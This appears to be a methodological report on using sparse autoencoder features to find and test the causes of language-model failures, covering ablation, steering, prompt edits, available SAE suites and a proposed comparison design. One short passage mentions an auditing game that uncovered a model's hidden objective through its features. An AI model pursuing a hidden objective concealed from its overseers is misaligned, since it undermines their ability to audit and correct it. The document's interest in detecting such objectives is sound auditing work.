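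Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give a clear example of the difference between a feature and the activations that contain it. They used the feature for known entities that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. The model was more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Common names also raised the feature's activation. These were the changes in accuracy across 500 pairs of questions:

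| Change to the question with the alias | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use the common name | +11.2 points |
| Copy the whole activation vector from the common-name question | +10.6 points |
| Copy only the feature's value from the common-name question | −0.2 points |

The activations at that layer and token contained nearly everything needed for the improvement, but the feature contained almost none of it. An analyst who tested only the feature could have wrongly concluded that this part of the model didn't matter.

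Redundancy can also hide a real cause. Suppose a model fails whenever at least one of two features, A and B, is active, and both are active on the failed prompts:

| Prompt | Edit | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | None | Active | Active | Wrong |
| Failed | Ablate A | Inactive | Active | Wrong |
| Failed | Ablate B | Active | Inactive | Wrong |
| Failed | Ablate both | Inactive | Inactive | Correct |
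| Correct | Activate A | Active | Inactive | Wrong |

Suppose features A and B are both active, and either one is enough to make the model answer wrongly. If the analyst ablates only one, the other keeps the answer wrong, even though both features cause the failure. Activating A on a prompt the model gets right does reveal its effect. If the model failed only when both features were active, ablating either one would repair the failure, and activating one alone would not cause it.

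Che and Li found a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B like the one in the table. They used the difference between the model's average activations on known and unknown entities, which is a direction in the undecomposed activations rather than an SAE feature. Llama declined to answer 45 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the direction's value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity reproduced 89% of this difference, but copying the value from known to unknown removed only 7%. Later layers may also compensate for an edit, which would make the effect of a removal look too small.

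Menon and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on arithmetic expressions. One of its features was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to complete the string. Forcing the feature to high, low or zero values didn't change how many expressions the model then wrote. The model almost always produced valid strings, so it must have kept track of what was missing in some other way.

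Editing many features together can change a model's behavior. Che and Li tested 147 features that earlier research had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. Swapping the features' values between singular and plural sentences transferred about 95% of the model's preference for one verb form over the other, in both directions. This experiment studied a grammatical skill in a tiny model, not a failure, but it suggests following up the GPT-2 audit by ablating all the features that track "the keys" at once.

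Strong steering with a feature can change a model's behaviour even if ordinary variation in that feature has little to do with the behaviour. Steering Gemma 2 2B strongly with Ferrando and colleagues' feature for unknown entities raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li instead set the feature on the entity's last token to a high value within its natural range, the share changed by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it beyond that range raised the share by 12 points.

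### Changing the prompt instead

An analyst can also test a hypothesis without editing any activations, by changing the property in the prompt and checking whether the tested model's answer changes. This works whichever model the hypothesis came from. The logic puzzle with Omar and Mahmoud tested a hypothesis from Qwen3-4B's own features, and the new problems for Tulu-3 tested hypotheses from a reader's features. The method also works when the tested model doesn't represent the property and there is therefore nothing to ablate.

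As with Tulu-3, the result is causal evidence about the prompt, not about the model's internals. An edit to the text rarely changes only one thing. Replacing "BFP4F" with "Battlefield Play4Free" makes the name more familiar, but also makes it longer and shows that it has to do with battles. Several different edits are therefore better than one, especially if competing explanations predict different results.

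For GPT-2's trouble with "the keys", two such explanations are that the word brings up cryptography and that "the keys to" usually continues with a thing. These edits could separate them:

| New ending of the prompt | Prediction if cryptography is the problem | Prediction if the usual continuation is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| "gave the cipher to" | Mostly wrong | Mostly correct |
| "gave the answer to" | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
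| "gave the flowers to" | Mostly correct | Mostly correct |

If the first two endings both caused failures, neither explanation would be enough on its own. If neither ending caused a failure, the problem would be more specific to "the keys", and the analyst could try "the key", "some keys" and "the car keys" next.

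## Which activations should be used with a given model, budget and question?

Own features require a suitable SAE and access to the tested model's weights, or at least its activations, whereas reader features require only the prompts and the failure marks. The choice often depends on whether someone has published a suitable SAE for the tested model, and most published SAEs are for fairly small open models.

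### Which models have public SAEs?

Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform for exploring models' internals, hosts SAEs from many research groups. The suite for Google's Gemma 3 models is probably the most complete. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for every layer of five models, with separate versions for the base and chat models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. These are some of the main options in late 2026:

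| Model | Source of the SAEs | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma Scope 2 | All | 16,000 or 256,000, and up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Qwen-Scope | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | All | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | 50 | 65,536 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | David Chanin | Include 7, 21 and 35 | 65,536 |

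Individual researchers have made many of the newer SAEs, including those for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, so new models may have no SAEs until volunteers train them.

The largest open models are mostly impractical to analyze. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model was not on Neuronpedia in October. Even a published SAE doesn't help an analyst who can't run the model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 and acknowledged that most independent researchers would find the model difficult to run.

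### What does it cost to train one?

Training a single SAE can take little compute. In Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B*, collecting activations from one layer and training an SAE with 16,384 features on about 50 million tokens took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Ghosh and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B suggest that many features of an SAE trained on so little data would change with longer training.

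Training a whole suite takes far more resources than training a single SAE. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains 64 SAEs, one for each layer, each trained on 110 million tokens of code. Google DeepMind's first suite, *Gemma Scope*, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. For Gemma Scope 2, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, according to a summary by Endigest. A search for failures usually needs only one or two layers, and the analyst can limit labelling to the highest-ranking features.

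### Does a base model's SAE still work after fine-tuning?

Most deployed models are fine-tuned, but many public SAEs come from base models. In Qwen-Scope, six of the seven models are base versions. The model card *SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50* describes using a base model's SAE on a later version as reasonable in most situations. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that SAEs from the base version of Dream 7B, which generates text by diffusion rather than strictly from left to right, transferred well to the chat version at five layers but not at the deepest one tested.

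The exceptions can be extreme. Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, measured how much of the variance in the activations each SAE explained:

$$\text{VE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here, $x_t$ is the activation vector on token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On the chat version of Gemma 4 E4B, the base model's SAEs at layers 7, 21 and 35 scored −1008, −268 and −69. The squared error at layer 7 was about a thousand times the variance. A failure search with these features would still have produced a ranking, but the ranking would have been meaningless.

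Tawfeek repaired the three SAEs by continuing to train them on the chat model's activations, which raised their scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. This took about 25 million tokens for each layer, half as many as Kroonen AI used to train an SAE from scratch.

Compression seems to do less damage, at least when done carefully. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that the official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4% after a method called Wanda removed half of the model's weights. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the figure to 7.7%.

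An SAE with a good overall score can still poorly describe what fine-tuning changed. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. It then passed only the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations through the base model's SAEs. The reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself at all six layers tested. But these SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, and they add the same constant vector to every reconstruction, which could swamp a small difference. Consistent with this, the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the SAEs would fail on the fine-tuned model's full activations.

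Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly whether an existing SAE reveals a new behaviour. They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B to have quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts, and looked for relevant features that had become more active. On prompts about unrelated topics, the signal exceeded the noise in only one of 12 models. On military prompts, it exceeded the noise in all five submarine models, but food prompts revealed little about models that preferred Italian food. A failure search resembles the easier setting, where prompts relate to the quirk, because it uses prompts on which the failure occurred.

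Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features. Dugan and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had lower error and fewer active features than SAEs trained on the base model, but the base model's features were far better at detecting AI-written text.

Before searching, an analyst can measure the variance explained on the prompts to be studied. Short test sentences are not enough. Tawfeek notes that the Gemma 4 base SAEs scored 0.87 to 0.89 on seven short texts from the base model, but 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79 on longer ones. One token in a thousand accounted for more than half of the squared error, so the analyst can also check whether a few tokens dominate the score.

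### Practical limits of a reader

Using a reader means running a second model over all the text, but a modest one may be enough. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used Gemma 3 12B and one of its SAEs to choose training examples for both a Llama and a Qwen model. They ran all their experiments on a server with two 48 GB graphics cards. Their ranking favoured features that were strongly and consistently active, and the same four ranked highest for two different datasets. A reader's most active features may therefore reveal little about a particular set of prompts, so a failure search should compare prompts the tested model got wrong with prompts it got right.

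Long prompts are a problem for SAEs. Goodfire's interface limited Jiang and colleagues to 2,048 tokens. The company deprecated that interface in February 2026, but analysts can still use the SAE, which Goodfire published in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Even without the limit, the features may not work on longer text. McDougall and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so someone studying a 20,000-token transcript would first have to check how well the SAE reconstructs activations at that length.

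The SAE's training data should also resemble the text being analyzed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on web text worked less well for chat. Goodfire suspects this is because many important features are active on the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Goodfire trained its Llama 3.3 70B SAE only on chats, so it probably works less well for contracts or source code. Gemma Scope 2 has both base and chat versions, and the Qwen3.8 suite may be better for code.

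Publishers may also have removed features from a dictionary. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company removed about 3.5% of the features for that model and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include dead features, which are never active, and harmful features, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crime. A search with such a dictionary could miss why a model mishandles violent requests.

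This problem may also affect searches of a model's own features. Removing 30% of a 65,536-feature dictionary leaves about 45,900, close to the roughly 45,000 Llama features that Bohacek and colleagues counted in Competency Gaps. If they used the filtered dictionary, it could have shown that Llama did badly on prompts that call for a refusal without having features for what those prompts asked for.

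### Five situations

The recommendations here are inferences from the evidence, not the results of a direct comparison between the two sources.

For an open model with a suitable SAE, the analyst should start with the model's own features. The model has to process the prompts anyway, and the analyst can intervene on any feature that turns up. The case for this is strongest for factual questions, where a model's own activations had a small advantage beyond the early layers, so an SAE from the middle of the model or later is better. For mathematics, a reader's features are a reasonable substitute if the reader has the better SAE.

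When an open model has no SAE, the best option depends mostly on the model's size. If the model is a fine-tuned version of one with an SAE, checking whether that SAE transfers takes little time. If it has around 9 billion parameters, training a new SAE for one layer is affordable. For a model as large as Kimi K3, it makes more sense to start with a reader and train an SAE only if a hypothesis about the model's internals seems worth testing. An analyst who only wants to predict failures can train a probe on the raw activations instead.

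Only a closed model's developer, and evaluators the developer gives access, can use the model's own features. Everyone else has to use a reader, or a method that works on text alone, and should limit their conclusions to properties of the input. Access to the model's features can be valuable. Szablewski and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which teams identified a model's hidden objective by inspecting its active SAE features. An evaluator without access could use a reader to find a few input properties that cause failures, then ask the developer to investigate those internally.

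To compare several models, a single reader is the simplest choice. Its features for a prompt are the same whichever model answers, so there are no dictionaries to match, and no need to train a shared one. Let $a_i$ be a reader feature's activation on prompt $i$, and let $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ be the results of models A and B. The difference between the two models' Competency Gaps scores is then

$$\chi_A - \chi_B = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,(s_i^A - s_i^B)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

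Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the numerator of the difference in accuracy. Suppose a feature is equally active on 200 prompts, of which only model A gets 30 right and only model B gets 10 right. The difference is (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10. Since prompts that are too hard for both models can't create a difference, this comparison largely avoids mistaking a prompt's difficulty for a model's weakness. If one model stands out, its own features can help to investigate why.

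When the analyst suspects that the tested model lacks a concept, that model's own features are the wrong place to look for it. If the analyst can name the concept, features may be unnecessary. For example, a language model can mark which prompts contain a double negation, and the analyst can then compare failure rates on prompts with and without one. A reader is more useful when the analyst suspects that something is missing but can't say what. The reader should do well on the prompts the tested model fails, since it is then more likely to represent the relevant property. Finding the property in the reader doesn't show that the tested model lacks it, so the analyst still has to check the tested model.

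### A fair head-to-head test

A direct test would show whether a model's own features lead to better explanations. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B are good candidates because both have SAEs for their chat versions, with about 50 active features per token and dictionaries of 64,000 and 80,000 features respectively. An analyst could use layer 31 of Gemma and layer 32 of Qwen, which are both about halfway through the model.

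Each model should serve as both tested model and reader. Otherwise, a better dictionary could look like an advantage for own features. Suppose each search proposes 20 hypotheses, and these are the numbers that held-out prompts confirm:

| Source of features | Gemma's failures | Qwen's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen | 8 | 9 |

Someone who studied only Gemma's failures would report an advantage of four hypotheses for own features. But Gemma's features also do better on Qwen's failures. Averaging the advantage over both tested models cancels any general difference in quality between the dictionaries:

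$$\frac{(12 - 8) + (9 - 11)}{2} = 1$$

Even that advantage could be due to chance in SAE training. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with different random seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at each of four layers. Repeating the search with these SAEs would show how much the count varies when the model stays the same.

Every search should use the same prompts, rule for pooling activations, ranking method and number of hypotheses. One language model should relabel the top features from both dictionaries, because published labels differ in quality. The judge that checks the hypotheses should not be shown which source each one came from. The hypotheses also need to hold on prompts from a dataset that was not used in the search.

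The test set has to be large. Suppose a property appears in 10% of prompts and raises the failure rate from 25% to 35%. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 hypotheses, the analyst needs about 3,700 held-out prompts for an 80% chance of confirming it.

The disagreement subset deserves a separate analysis of whether each confirmed property predicts which of the two models failed. Properties that merely make questions hard should mostly drop out, leaving those specific to one model. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, only 740 of the 3,700 remain, so this analysis needs an even larger question set.

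The comparison should also include methods that use only the text. A language model can read samples of failed and correct prompts and propose 20 hypotheses, and an SAE trained on text embeddings can supply another 20. If the language model did about as well as the features, as it did in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, whether to use activations at all would matter more than which ones to use.

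### Using both sources

Until someone runs such a test, using both sources where possible seems sensible. The following procedure is a proposal that combines steps from the studies above:

1. Run the tested model, mark its failures and estimate each prompt's difficulty from other models' answers. Set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Search the remaining prompts with reader features. If the weights and an SAE are available, check the reconstruction and search with own features too. Ask a language model for hypotheses as well.
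3. Read the prompts on which the top features are active, and write each hypothesis as a property of the input. Record which source it came from.
4. Test the hypotheses on the held-out prompts, controlling for length and difficulty.
5. Edit prompts to add or remove each surviving property, and check whether the tested model's answers change from right to wrong or back.
6. If the weights are available, intervene on the tested model's activations to investigate how the property has its effect.

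An analyst with a small budget can stop after step 5 and still have causal evidence about inputs.

The record from step 3 helps to decide what to do next. If both sources yield the same property, the agreement adds no evidence about the tested model's internals, because both searches used the same text and the same failure marks. If the property comes only from the reader, the edits in step 5 can help to explain why. If an edit changes the tested model's output, the model's activations must differ too, so its SAE or the chosen layer probably missed the property. If an edit changes the correct answer but not the model's output, the model may lack the concept, and probes are the next step. A property found only among own features could reflect what the model can recall, or it could be a quirk of one dictionary, which a second SAE could help to rule out.

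Step 6 works best with several kinds of intervention: ablating groups of related features, making the same edits to random features, and copying whole activation vectors between prompts. A successful repair alone can be misleading. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked features by how active they were on the response and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. *Qwen-Scope* describes this feature as an explanation of the failure, but a feature for Chinese would be active on the response whatever had made the model switch languages. To find the trigger, an analyst would have to compare this prompt with similar ones that the model answered entirely in English.
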